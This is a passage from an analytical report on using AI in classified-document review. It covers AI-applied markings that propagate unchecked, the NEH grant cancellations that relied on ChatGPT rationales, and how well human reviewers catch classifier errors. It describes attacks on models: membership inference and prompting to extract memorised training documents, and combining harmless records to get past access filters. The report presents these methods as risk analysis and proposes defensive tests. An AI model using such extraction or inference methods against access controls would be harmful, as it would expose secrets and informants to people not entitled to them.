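ARLIS objects to relying on one large model to predict which text is exempt from release. Nobody can explain such a model's predictions or trace where they came from, and if it is wrong, the agency has to replace the whole model. ARLIS would instead give each exemption in a declassification guide its own small model or search. In a demonstration on Vietnam War material, the tool for one exemption searched for Agent Orange or napalm, and the tool for another searched for references to neutral countries. When a reviewer moved the cursor over a highlighted passage, the program displayed the reason for the highlight.

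Brundage's slides also describe a State Department cable for which the department's model returned only "unsure", while the ARLIS software named an exemption that might apply. A reviewer can check a named exemption against the text and disagree with it, which isn't possible with a bare score.

The position still allows some automation. ARLIS thinks software can apply some exemptions automatically, such as those based on a single keyword, while others "will always require human review". In its flow chart, the automated step seems to lead only to withholding, so a program might keep a passage closed without anyone reading it. That protects secrets, but a historian who asked for the document would still want somebody to take responsibility for the refusal.

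ARLIS also gives protecting classified information as its reason for keeping people at the centre. That reason would be much weaker if a trial showed that software protected secrets better than reviewers do, but the argument from legal authority would be unaffected.

"Human-centric" can also describe very different amounts of human work. At the same meeting, the State Department presented its cable pilot as deliberately keeping humans in the loop. Yet when people look for national security secrets in the cables that its model recommends for release, they apparently read only a sample.

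### How one wrong marking spreads

Those who want a person to make the decision worry most about proposals that nobody consciously adopts. Suppose the analyst's assistant writes a paragraph on the number of dry docks at the foreign port. The number comes from the Unclassified trade report, and anyone may know it. The assistant marks the paragraph Secret anyway, perhaps because most paragraphs it has seen about naval ports were Secret.

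A marking that an AI system applies looks exactly like one an official applies. It has the usual letter at the start of the paragraph and banner on the page, and the agency's document system gives the file a reference number. Readers trust this format because the rules make a person accountable for it.

The assistant's output also gives no sign of doubt. The assistant prints the same word whether the model assigned Secret a slightly higher probability than Unclassified or a far higher one. If it explains the marking, it may write that the paragraph reveals the capacity of a foreign military facility, which sounds reasonable and fits one of the order's categories. An unsure junior officer might have put a question mark in the margin or telephoned someone.

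A colleague then copies the paragraph into a briefing, without the line at the foot of the original summary saying that an AI system had drafted it. She ought to be suspicious that the marking has no name on it, because every derivative marking must show who applied it. However, under Obama's order, information assigned a level keeps that level even when the other required markings are absent, and holders are directed to ask a classification authority to supply them. This rule covers only levels assigned under the order, and the assistant's was not, but she can't tell that from the page. She therefore sensibly treats the paragraph as Secret and may never ask about the missing markings.

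The briefing becomes a source for other documents. The officials who write these copy the "Secret" marking, as the rules on derivative classification require, and put their own names beside it. Each official vouches only for having copied the marking correctly, but a later reader sees the name and assumes that somebody judged the content.

If two new documents draw on each earlier one, 30 more will carry the marking after four rounds of copying (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). A reviewer who receives a public request for the number of docks may look up how the agency has treated the subject and find 30 documents with the same marking. They all repeat one judgment, which no person made. The reviewer cites them as precedent and refuses the request. An official updating the classification guide may also rely on them, and once the official approves it, the mistake becomes an official determination.

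Data scientists might also train the next classifier on these documents. It would learn to label the number of docks Secret, and anyone who tested it against the same collection would count that label as correct.

Correcting the first summary wouldn't correct the rest. Derivative documents list their sources, but a source doesn't list the documents that later draw on it, so somebody would have to search for all 30.

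This sequence is a prediction from the marking rules, and a careless clerk could start it as easily as an AI system. But an investigator who traced the error to a clerk could ask what they were thinking. An AI system can also start many more such sequences in a day, so it is more important that somebody checks the first marking.

### When a file "shows" misconduct

Readers can infer in the same way that an assistant's findings of fact carry authority. An inspector's file might contain a complaint accusing a manager of steering a contract to a relative, the manager's denial, and an auditor's note that an invoice is missing. An official asks for a summary, and the assistant writes that the file "shows" the manager awarded the contract improperly.

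None of the three documents establishes that. An institution normally reaches such a conclusion only after an authorised person has weighed the evidence and heard the accused, who can usually appeal. But if the summary is filed in the case system under the heading "Findings", a promotion panel could easily mistake it for the outcome of an investigation. The manager can't appeal because no decision has been made, and may not even know the summary exists.

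Access limits can make this worse. If panel members have permission to read the summary but not the complaint, they can't discover that "shows" should have been "alleges". Attributing each claim to whoever made it would remove most of the danger, though readers in a hurry could still mistake a well-supported allegation for a finding.

### The humanities grants

The best-documented case of short AI verdicts feeding into official action comes from grant funding rather than the handling of secrets. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. McMahon (2026), the judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations violated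 free speech and equal protection, and that the people who carried them out had no authority to do so.

NEH's own staff began the review by rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable, according to its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few other subjects that the new administration opposed. They sent the ratings to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump had created to cut spending. Neither man had any experience running grants.

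Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Each answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by an explanation of under 120 characters, which left little room for uncertainty. Fox didn't define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses.

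Fox then combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in one spreadsheet, where each grant had a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale". He and Cavanaugh gave the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had produced any of the rationales and testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. When lawyers later showed him examples, he disagreed with several. One rationale linked a plan for digitising old books with movable flaps to "inclusivity", and he said it mischaracterised the grant.

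On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationales showed no connection with DEI. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name as the signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald had only allowed them to use his name. The lists covered 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived.

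ChatGPT supplied reasons, Fox and Cavanaugh decided, and the letters carried McDonald's name. The government maintained in court that McDonald had made the final decision, but McMahon found that DOGE had made it, without any statutory authority. She also found that the law didn't allow anyone, including the chairman, to cancel grants in bulk on ideological grounds, so a genuine signature from McDonald wouldn't have made the cancellations lawful.

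The government also argued that any discrimination in the classifications was ChatGPT's doing. As quoted in SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected*, the judge called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and refused to distinguish it from the government. Under the judge's reasoning, officials are still responsible for a classification they get from a machine.

The letters also contained an unsupported finding of fact. One version included the claim that the recipient's grant "materially fails to comply with" the terms of the grant agreement, but McMahon found that DOGE had never examined whether recipients were complying. There is no sign that AI wrote that sentence, but any recipient would have taken it as the agency's conclusion about their work.

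Establishing who had done what took a long time. The 27 documents the government first gave the court as the official record of the decision didn't show who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, and they contained no trace of ChatGPT. These facts emerged only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, and lawyers questioned the people involved under oath. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) still describes McDonald as cancelling the grants based on information from subordinates. That is roughly what the letters implied, but the judge found otherwise.

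The judge ruled on 7 May 2026, 13 months after the letters. The ruling ordered the government to rescind them but didn't require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

The case supports the argument for authorised decisions, with two reservations. First, AI wasn't essential to what went wrong. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal", and DOGE would still have lacked authority even if he had written every rationale himself. Second, Congress gave the power over these grants to NEH's chairman by statute, which a president can't change by executive order, but most classification authority comes from an executive order, so a president has much more freedom to change who exercises it.

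### The veterans' contracts

A case at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, is harder to judge. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no experience in health care or government, had written a program to find contracts the department could do without. He finished the first version on his second day.

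The program gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and told it to spare anything that involved direct patient care. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE". It also listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. A companion ProPublica article describes an internet service contract that was marked for cancellation because the model's instructions were unclear and contradictory.

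Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, that they corrected errors, and that no contract ended without human review. A department spokesman said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many people inside the department told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

Reporters identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall. These figures don't show that the label caused any cancellation, since officials may have had their own reasons. Two dozen is also a small share of 2,000, though it counts only the cancellations reporters could confirm.

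If the department's account is accurate, the program made proposals and authorised people decided, as supporters of human decisions recommend. Outsiders can't check this, because the department hasn't said who decided on which contract or why. Democrats in Congress asked for details without success, and two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate, as ProPublica later reported. The department could have answered most of their questions by giving a name and a short reason for each cancellation.

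Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." A VA employee who received a list with 2,000 contracts marked "munchable" might not have known that the program's own developer advised against acting on its output.

### Signatures on things nobody has read

Critics reply that officials have always signed things they haven't read, and that this happens at NEH even when it works normally. Adam Wolfson, who has twice been its acting chairman, testified that chairs accept the advisory council's grant recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trust the peer review behind them. If a chair can rely on other people's reading when signing, it isn't obvious why an official shouldn't rely on a well-tested model.

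Part of the answer is that somebody had read those applications. Expert panels, agency staff and the council had all considered them before they reached the chairman, and any of these people could have explained their recommendation. In April 2025 nobody involved in the final selection had read the applications. Signing unread papers is reasonable when the signer knows who read them and has reason to trust those readers. An official who relies on a model is vouching for the model's tests, so those tests must be good and the official must understand what they measured.

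The critics are right that a name alone proves very little. McDonald's name on the letters was worse than no name, because an unsigned letter might have led recipients to ask who had decided. A signature means what readers think it means only if the signer knows what part the software played, has the time and material to judge the case, and is free to say no. McDonald did not know what part the software played and was not free to say no. Some VA staff seem to have lacked time. Before Lavingia arrived, employees who wanted to save a contract had to justify it in no more than 255 characters, and one recalled having only a few hours.

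Even when an official signs carelessly, investigators have somebody to question. Lawyers asked Fox why he accepted a rationale for classing a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans as DEI, and he answered that the film focused on a single race. That answer became evidence against the government. Asking ChatGPT the same question a year later would have produced new text, but probably not a reliable account of why it gave the original answer.

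A signature also prevents mistakes only to the extent that reviewers catch the machine's errors, and experiments can measure how often they do. If they rarely do, the main reason to require a named official is that people can find out afterwards what happened and who should answer for it. That helps a lot when the government has cancelled someone's grant, but it doesn't help an informant whose name has already been released.

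The critics' best point is about delay. If a person must decide on each of the State Department's millions of classified emails, many will stay closed for years because no one has reached them, even though the order requires agencies to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification. No official has to sign or explain a decision to leave a document in the queue. People who want a named person behind every release should object to this almost as much as to an unsigned marking.

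The order's treatment of 25-year-old records suggests a compromise. Officials could decide case by case where a mistake would be grave or the decision calls for discretion. For the rest, they could approve written rules under their own names, and would then have to answer for what the software did under those rules. The Pentagon's ACME pilot could work like this if officials make the original decisions and its tools only apply them. The pilot would be much harder to defend if an official approved thousands of new classifications at once without knowing what was in the documents.

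## Do access limits hold when documents are combined or used for training?

Filtering documents before they reach the model protects secrets only if two conditions hold. First, anyone allowed to read each of several documents must also be allowed to know what they reveal together, a condition that combining documents can break. Second, the model must contain no restricted information beyond what the software gives it, so training it on restricted files breaks this condition.

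### Three harmless records

Suppose an archive contains three Unclassified records about an invented army base:

1. A supply order asks for 600 sets of arctic clothing by 10 January.
2. A newsletter for families of the base's 9th Bridging Battalion advertises a course on coping with six months apart, starting in late January.
3. A transport contract books 580 seats on 20 January from the airfield beside the base to Tromsø, in northern Norway.

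The supply order doesn't identify a unit, the newsletter doesn't include a destination, and the contract doesn't identify the travellers. Together, they suggest that the battalion will leave for northern Norway on 20 January and stay for about six months, which would be useful for an adversary to know in advance.

Suppose a user without a clearance asks an assistant what the battalion is doing this winter. The software checks each record's label against the user's permissions, and all three records pass. It then labels the answer Unclassified, the highest label among its sources. The user has learned about the deployment even though every step worked as designed.

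The 2009 executive order's rule on compilations could apply here, because no single record links the battalion to Norway. But the assistant's answer isn't formally classified unless an official with original classification authority decides that revealing the link would damage national security, or a classification guide already covers the point. Either way, the three records would probably stay Unclassified, so the filter would keep passing them.

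This rule works best when compiling records takes effort. An analyst who spends a week on a study of troop movements may well notice that it has become sensitive and send it to someone with the authority to classify it. But an AI assistant makes a new compilation for every question, in seconds, often for someone who never sees the separate records.

An agency can't realistically check every combination of records beforehand. An archive of 10,000 records contains about 167 billion possible sets of three, and each new record adds about 50 million more.

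It could check the answers instead. A classification guide might state that a unit's name, destination and departure date are Secret in combination, and a second model could look for that combination before the user sees the answer. This seems worth doing, but the check catches only combinations that someone has thought of, and the second model will miss some of those, as GPT-5.1 did in the company tests described earlier.

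A user can also ask about the clothing, the course and the flight separately and infer the secret themselves, so no single answer contains it. Software could track what each person has read and refuse the last record to anyone who has seen the other two, but the refusal would suggest that the records matter, and two colleagues could still share what they know.

People could already do this with patience and a search engine. If all three records are public, an adversary can give them to its own AI system, so restricting the agency's assistant achieves little. The better remedy is to stop publishing one of the records, perhaps by leaving the destination out of the contract. An agency could also use an assistant to search its own unclassified files for dangerous combinations before an adversary finds them.

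It isn't clear how often current models would find such a combination in a real archive. Most of the access tests described earlier put the forbidden fact in front of the model and counted how often the model revealed it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reveal unauthorised information by combining or inferring it, but their leak rate counts restricted details that the supplied documents already contained. A model could score zero on that test and still work out where the battalion is going. The best models would probably solve this tidy example easily, but an archive full of irrelevant and contradictory records would be much harder, for people as well as models.

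### The plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already answered questions in classified settings, but training them on the data would be new. A defence official, speaking on background, expected the training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks. The Pentagon did not comment before publication.

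AI companies would train models on classified data in accredited data centres, each holding the data and a copy of the model, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

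Those precautions mostly protect the data from outsiders. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center and previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was more worried about people inside the department. According to Libertatea's *Ministerul de Război al Statelor Unite antrenează Inteligența Artificială*, he didn't expect the information to become public, because the models are for military use. But he warned that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get classified information from it that they had no right to see. In myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, he gives the example of an operative's name reaching military users without the necessary clearance. The name could also reach someone who has a Top Secret clearance but doesn't need to know it.

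Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, a model that has learned from a set of files needs a label that dominates all of theirs. If the files are Secret and cover naval, informant and nuclear categories, only someone with a Secret clearance and access to all three categories may use the model. Each added category gives the model more information but reduces the number of people who may use it. Almost nobody could lawfully use a model trained on a whole agency's archive. The department could avoid this by training separate versions for different groups of users, and the reports don't rule that out.

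ISOO's ban came later the same month, but it probably doesn't prevent the plan, which would use accredited centres.

No one has publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer wanted to extend GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* describes the platform's versions of ChatGPT and Grok as "military-specific", which could mean only that they are commercial products with their own settings on a government network. The department has accredited them only for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Vincent reports that several suppliers' models were running on classified systems by September, but a model can run there without being trained on the files. A Pentagon official told German that the department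 wanted AI tools at all classification levels, but declined to discuss the timeline or how the software would work. The training plan may have stalled or may be going ahead in secret.

### What a model remembers

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next word in each document. Some memorisation is therefore hard to avoid, and it generally increases with model size and the number of times a text appears in training.

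The most direct way to measure it is to give the model the beginning of a training document and see how well it predicts the rest. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, gave models the first half of a document and measured their *perplexity* on the second half:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of pieces of text in the second half and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct piece at step *i*. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. A model that was certain of every piece would score 1.

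Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with ten passes over each document, had a perplexity of 1.4 on documents from its training, where a lower number means better prediction. After retraining without those documents, it scored 15.4. At those average rates, its chance of writing the next 20 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly right is about 1 in 840 if the documents were in its training and 1 in 6 × 10²³ if they were not. Someone who knew how a training document began could recover the next line or so by asking a few thousand times, or much sooner if the model always chose the most likely next token.

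Another method is *membership inference*, in which an auditor tries to tell from a model's output whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version checks how well the model predicts the text. A better one compares the result with that of a reference model that never trained on the text, so that ordinary phrases, which any model predicts well, don't count as evidence. Researchers often report the results as the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from elsewhere. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

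Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tried five such attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B after fine-tuning the models on separate subject areas. Every attack scored at least 0.93 on four of five collections of text. These scores probably overstate memorisation, because the comparison texts came from other subject areas, so an attack could succeed partly by recognising the subject.

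The fifth collection, of medical research questions, is a better test because software had divided it artificially into ten groups of similar material. The simplest attack on Llama scored 0.81 and, with one false alarm allowed in a hundred, identified 16% of the training texts. The attack with a reference model scored almost 1 and identified 98%. The model had memorised the same amount in both cases, so a weak attack's failure to identify training texts is very little evidence that they are safe.

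Checking whether a model was trained on a text is easier than extracting the text from it, because the auditor already has the text. But the check alone can be harmful. If someone obtains what looks like a leaked intelligence report, signs that a model was trained on it help to prove that the report is genuine.

Both studies fine-tuned fairly small models on narrow collections, so we can't infer from the results how much a larger military model would reveal. They do show that fine-tuning can leave a detailed record of individual documents in a model's parameters. Teaching the model to refuse, or steering its activations, may keep that record out of its answers but doesn't remove it.

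### A separate adapter for each group

One remedy is to store what the model learns from each group's documents separately. An *adapter* is a small set of parameters that engineers add to a model and train while leaving the original parameters unchanged. In the most common kind, called LoRA, the adapter changes a table of parameters *W* into

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables have a width of 32, the adapter stores about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Software can add or remove it for each question.

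In AdapterSwap, engineers sort the documents by who may read them and train a separate adapter on each group. When a user asks a question, the software excludes the adapters that user may not access, then chooses the one trained on the documents most similar to the question. Fleshman and colleagues imagine a cardiologist and a finance clerk who both ask a hospital's assistant what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patients' payments, and the clerk gets one based on payroll and supplies.

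The researchers tested the method on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a permission group. The table shows perplexity on the second halves of documents; lower numbers mean better recall. The software chose the adapter for the first two columns, and the researchers used the adapter trained on the document's site for the last two.

| Base model | With access | Without access | Before removing documents | After removing them and retraining |
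|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

Blocking an adapter removed most of the model's information about a site's pages. But the software chose the right adapter only 69–81% of the time, so some users would get poor answers about material they were allowed to see.

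Combining adapters worked much less well. When the software mixed the two most likely adapters, Mistral's perplexity rose from 1.9 to 34.8, which is worse than its score with no access to the right adapter. This is a serious problem because most employees belong to more than one group.

Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways of serving a user with several permissions. *Activate* switches on all the relevant adapters and averages their effects. *Merge* combines the adapters' parameters in advance. *Union* trains a new adapter on the pooled documents for each combination of permissions a user might have. The researchers used short factual questions in ten subject areas and gave the user access to two. They measured how far the rate of exactly correct answers fell when the software used adapters for the wrong areas. A large fall means the right adapters supplied real knowledge. With Llama,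 the rate fell by 20 percentage points for Activate, 18 for Merge and 59 for Union.

Union works best but may need up to 2ⁿ − 1 adapters for *n* groups, or 1,023 for ten groups. Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer combinations in practice, but say their methods don't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps and scale poorly beyond a handful of groups. An intelligence agency with hundreds of compartments has that kind of structure. Lazier et al. (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, keep the adapters separate and merge their responses, giving more weight to adapters whose documents resemble the question. They report that this did at least as well as the leading ways of mixing adapters on two datasets.

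Zhang and colleagues object more broadly that separating privileged knowledge from general ability inside a model is nearly impossible without making the model worse. That seems right for a model already trained on everything, but it is less convincing for adapters, which contain no learned knowledge until engineers train them and which leave the model's general abilities in the original parameters.

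Adapters are attractive because they can guarantee correct access control. Jayaraman and colleagues call a response *relevant* to a user if the model computed it only from its general parameters and from parameters trained on material the user may read. Access control is correct if every response is relevant. An adapter system meets this condition by construction, as long as the software identifies the user correctly and attaches the right adapters. An auditor can check this by posing as two users with no permissions in common, asking the same question as each, and seeing whether the answers differ as much as they should.

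An adapter system is in effect another filter, which withholds adapters instead of documents, and it has the same weaknesses. Everyone in a group can draw on everything the group's adapter learned, whatever their current task. An adapter trained on the battalion's three Unclassified records could also reveal the deployment to anyone allowed to use it. A retrieval system can log which records the model read before it answered, but an adapter provides no such log, so an investigator would find it harder to work out how the deployment was revealed.

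### Differential privacy

Another remedy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two collections of records, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A training procedure *M* that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

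Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ. Lower values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Engineers usually achieve this by capping how much each record can change the parameters at each training step, then adding random noise.

If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, adding a report to the training data could raise a model's chance of naming an informant from 1% to at most 1.65%. This is good protection for a name that appears once.

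But the guarantee weakens quickly when a fact is repeated. If *k* records contain it, the multiplier becomes exp(*k*ε). For an informant named in 20 reports, that is exp(10), or about 22,000, so the upper limit on a 1% chance is far above 100%. The model might still not reveal him, but the guarantee no longer limits the chance that it will. Important facts in an archive often recur, because analysts quote each other's reports and summarise them for their superiors.

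An agency could treat all 20 reports as a single record. It would first have to find them all, including those that describe the informant without naming him, and then add much more noise to protect the larger record. The extra noise would make the model less accurate.

*DOMBA*, a method from Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, also relies on secrets being rare. It combines the predictions of two models trained on documents with different access restrictions, using an average close to the lower of the two probabilities. A name that appears in only one model's training documents is therefore unlikely to appear in an answer. This protection is much weaker if both sets of documents mention the informant.

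Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control because a user is either entitled to information or isn't, and differential privacy only limits probabilities. This is a fair reading of the rules, though adapter systems can also fail if the software attaches the wrong adapter. A more practical objection is that differential privacy hides a fact from everyone. The handler is entitled to know the informant's name, but a model trained to keep it from other users won't be able to tell the handler either.

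It makes more sense when an agency wants the model to learn a skill rather than particular facts. A model could learn to read damaged typescript or recognise types of ship from thousands of examples without having to memorise any one of them.

### Deleting, downgrading and revoking

Permissions change after a model has been trained. An agency may have to destroy a document, lower its classification, or take away a user's access to it.

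| Change | Retrieval | One adapter per group | One shared model trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a document | Remove it from the archive and the index | Retrain every adapter that learned from it | Return to an earlier version and retrain without it |
| Downgrade a document | Change its label | Train the lower group's adapter on it | No practical effect, because the model still holds the other secrets |
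| Revoke a user's access | Change the user's permissions | Stop attaching the adapter for that user | Withdraw the whole model from the user |

Retrieval handles all three changes most easily, usually by editing a database entry. Adapters handle revocation nearly as well, but deletion much less well. Fleshman and colleagues found that retraining one adapter was up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning again on the whole collection, but their system put each document in only one adapter. With Union and ten groups, a single document could have contributed to 512 of the 1,023 adapters.

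A mistake in marking is more urgent. If a clerk labels the informant's report Unclassified and a colleague notices a week later, a retrieval system can hide the report within minutes of the correction. An adapter trained on the report has to be withdrawn from everyone in the group until engineers retrain it. None of these methods can take back answers people have already read or remove a fact that other documents repeat.

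The argument for training is that retrieval also has limits. Fleshman and colleagues point out that a retrieval system may miss relevant documents, and that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and tends to favour material at the start and end. Their adapters were each trained on an average of more than 50 million pieces of text. Models now accept much longer inputs than in 2024, which weakens the argument. But an analyst looking for what a thousand reports have in common may still get a better answer from a model trained on all of them.

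The two approaches can work together, as Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge. An agency could train a shared model in general skills on material that all its users are allowed to read, and supply restricted facts through retrieval. This gives up some of the accuracy the Pentagon hopes to gain, but it avoids Mehta's problem and keeps deletion simple. On present evidence, it is the safer choice when users have different permissions. A small team whose members are all allowed to read the same files risks much less by training a model on them.

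### Tests that could settle the dispute

To measure the danger from combining documents, an agency could choose past deployments it has since declassified and collect the unclassified records from the months before each one. It would ask a model where each unit was going, then ask again without the records to check whether the model had learned the history in training. Experienced analysts would try the same task within a fixed time. If the model found no more than they did, the existing rule on compilations might be enough, although the model would still work faster. If it often found deployments that the analysts missed, the agency would have to reconsider what it leaves unclassified.

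To test whether access limits hold after training, researchers could plant invented secrets in the training data, some in one document and others in ten or a hundred, worded differently each time. They would train a shared model, a set of adapters and a model with differential privacy, and build a retrieval system on the same files. Testers posing as users without access would then try to extract the secrets with a fixed number of questions. Researchers should also report how well each system answered users entitled to the information.

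The Pentagon's planned trial on unclassified data would be a good opportunity to test for such leaks, because no one is harmed if a model reveals the name of an invented informant. As reported, though, the trial is meant to measure how well the models perform. A good result could encourage the department to move on to classified data without knowing how much of it the models would reveal to people not authorized to see it.

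## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Supporters and critics of automated review both rely on a person to check the machine's output. That check is worth little if the person rarely notices mistakes, which are easy to overlook when the machine is usually right.

In the earlier example of 100,000 records, the classifier marked 60 for release that should have stayed closed, along with 95,060 harmless ones. Suppose the agency assigns someone to read all the records marked for release. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves 12 secrets among them. If the same reviewer independently checks only half the records and accepts the classifier's answer for the rest, 36 remain. A reviewer who always follows the classifier leaves all 60. The agency's files would look the same in all three cases, with a reviewer's name beside every record.

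### Eight reviewers in Glasgow

The closest experiment to this situation took place at the University of Glasgow. *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) reports the main results, and *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), by the same researchers, gives a longer analysis. The eight participants were not professional reviewers, but they had a background in politics or international relations and knew the British Freedom of Information Act. After an hour of training, they searched real government documents for personal information and for information that could damage Britain's international relations. Experts from government departments had already judged the same documents, and the researchers treated the experts' judgements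 as correct.

Each participant read three batches of 20 documents, with five sensitive documents in each batch. They had no help with one batch. For another, a panel above each document said "Sensitive" or "Not-Sensitive", according to a classifier with a *balanced accuracy* of 0.7. This measure averages the share of sensitive documents found and the share of harmless documents cleared, so guessing scores about 0.5. The classifier found three of the five sensitive documents and cleared 12 of the 15 harmless ones:

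(3/5 + 12/15) / 2 = 0.7.

For the remaining batch, the predictions always matched the experts' judgements. Participants knew that the predictions could be wrong, but not how often.

The researchers created these predictions without an actual classifier, by taking the experts' answers and replacing some with errors that seemed believable. The table adds up the results for all eight participants.

| | No predictions | Medium classifier (0.7) | Perfect classifier |
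|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents found | 13 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Harmless documents cleared | 82 of 120 | 96 of 120 | 93 of 120 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Words read per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

The medium classifier raised the participants' balanced accuracy by 38% and their speed, adjusted for differences between readers and documents, by 72%. These are large improvements, but without predictions the participants did no better than guessing, and one of them found none of the five sensitive documents.

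Some of the participants' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements, since only one expert had judged each document, and experts in an earlier study by the same group agreed only moderately with each other. Eight participants are also too few for small differences to be reliable. The 2019 paper reported a significant gain in balanced accuracy between the medium and perfect classifiers, but the later paper, which corrected for multiple comparisons, did not.

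### When the prediction was wrong

Neither paper reports how accurate people were on the documents the classifier got wrong, but the later one gives each participant's results, which partly answer the question.

The medium classifier missed two of the five sensitive documents, so the eight participants had 16 chances in total to catch a miss. Two participants found four sensitive documents, so each must have caught at least one miss. Three others found only two, so each must have rejected at least one correct warning. Together, the participants correctly identified a sensitive document 23 times, but they would have done so 24 times by always copying the classifier. They must therefore have rejected one more correct warning than the number of misses they caught.

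The participants cleared 96 harmless documents, the same number as the medium classifier. They corrected at least five of its false alarms but raised just as many of their own. So they did much better with the classifier than without it, but no better than it would have done alone.

If the reviewers rejected 15% of the medium classifier's correct warnings, as they did with the perfect classifier, they caught only about three of the 16 misses. They had found a third of the sensitive documents without predictions, so a wrong "Not-Sensitive" label may have halved their chance of noticing a secret. The real figure could be quite different from this estimate, because the batches contained different documents and only five sensitive ones each. If reviewers caught misses at that rate in the 100,000-record example, about 50 of the 60 secrets would get through.

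Participants overruled about a fifth of the perfect predictions, and none of them agreed with every one. They had difficulty knowing which predictions to overrule. The panel also displayed a confidence score, which the researchers had assigned largely at random. Participants tended to agree more often when the score was higher, though the differences between individual levels weren't statistically significant.

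The reading speeds suggest that reviewers could miss a sensitive document because they read faster when the classifier labels it harmless. Participants read at 288 words per minute when they and the classifier both judged a document harmless, compared with 224 when they judged one harmless without predictions. They slowed to 188 when they judged a document harmless despite the classifier's warning. McDonald and colleagues think they were making sure they hadn't overlooked something. These differences weren't statistically significant, but readers would plausibly search more carefully after a warning and move on sooner after an all-clear.

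The software also made "Not-Sensitive" the easier classification to accept. The researchers asked participants to highlight the sensitive text in any document they called sensitive, whereas accepting "Not-Sensitive" required only a short comment.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could recruit less experienced reviewers, give them a classifier's predictions and keep the experts for riskier documents. That would probably work better than having inexperienced reviewers work alone. But these results give little reason to expect such reviewers to catch the classifier's mistakes, which is the usual reason for having human reviewers.

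The simulated classifiers also predate current models. The Glasgow participants saw only a label and a score, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation of why a document is safe to release. The explanation could help a reviewer spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

### Specialists at Sandia

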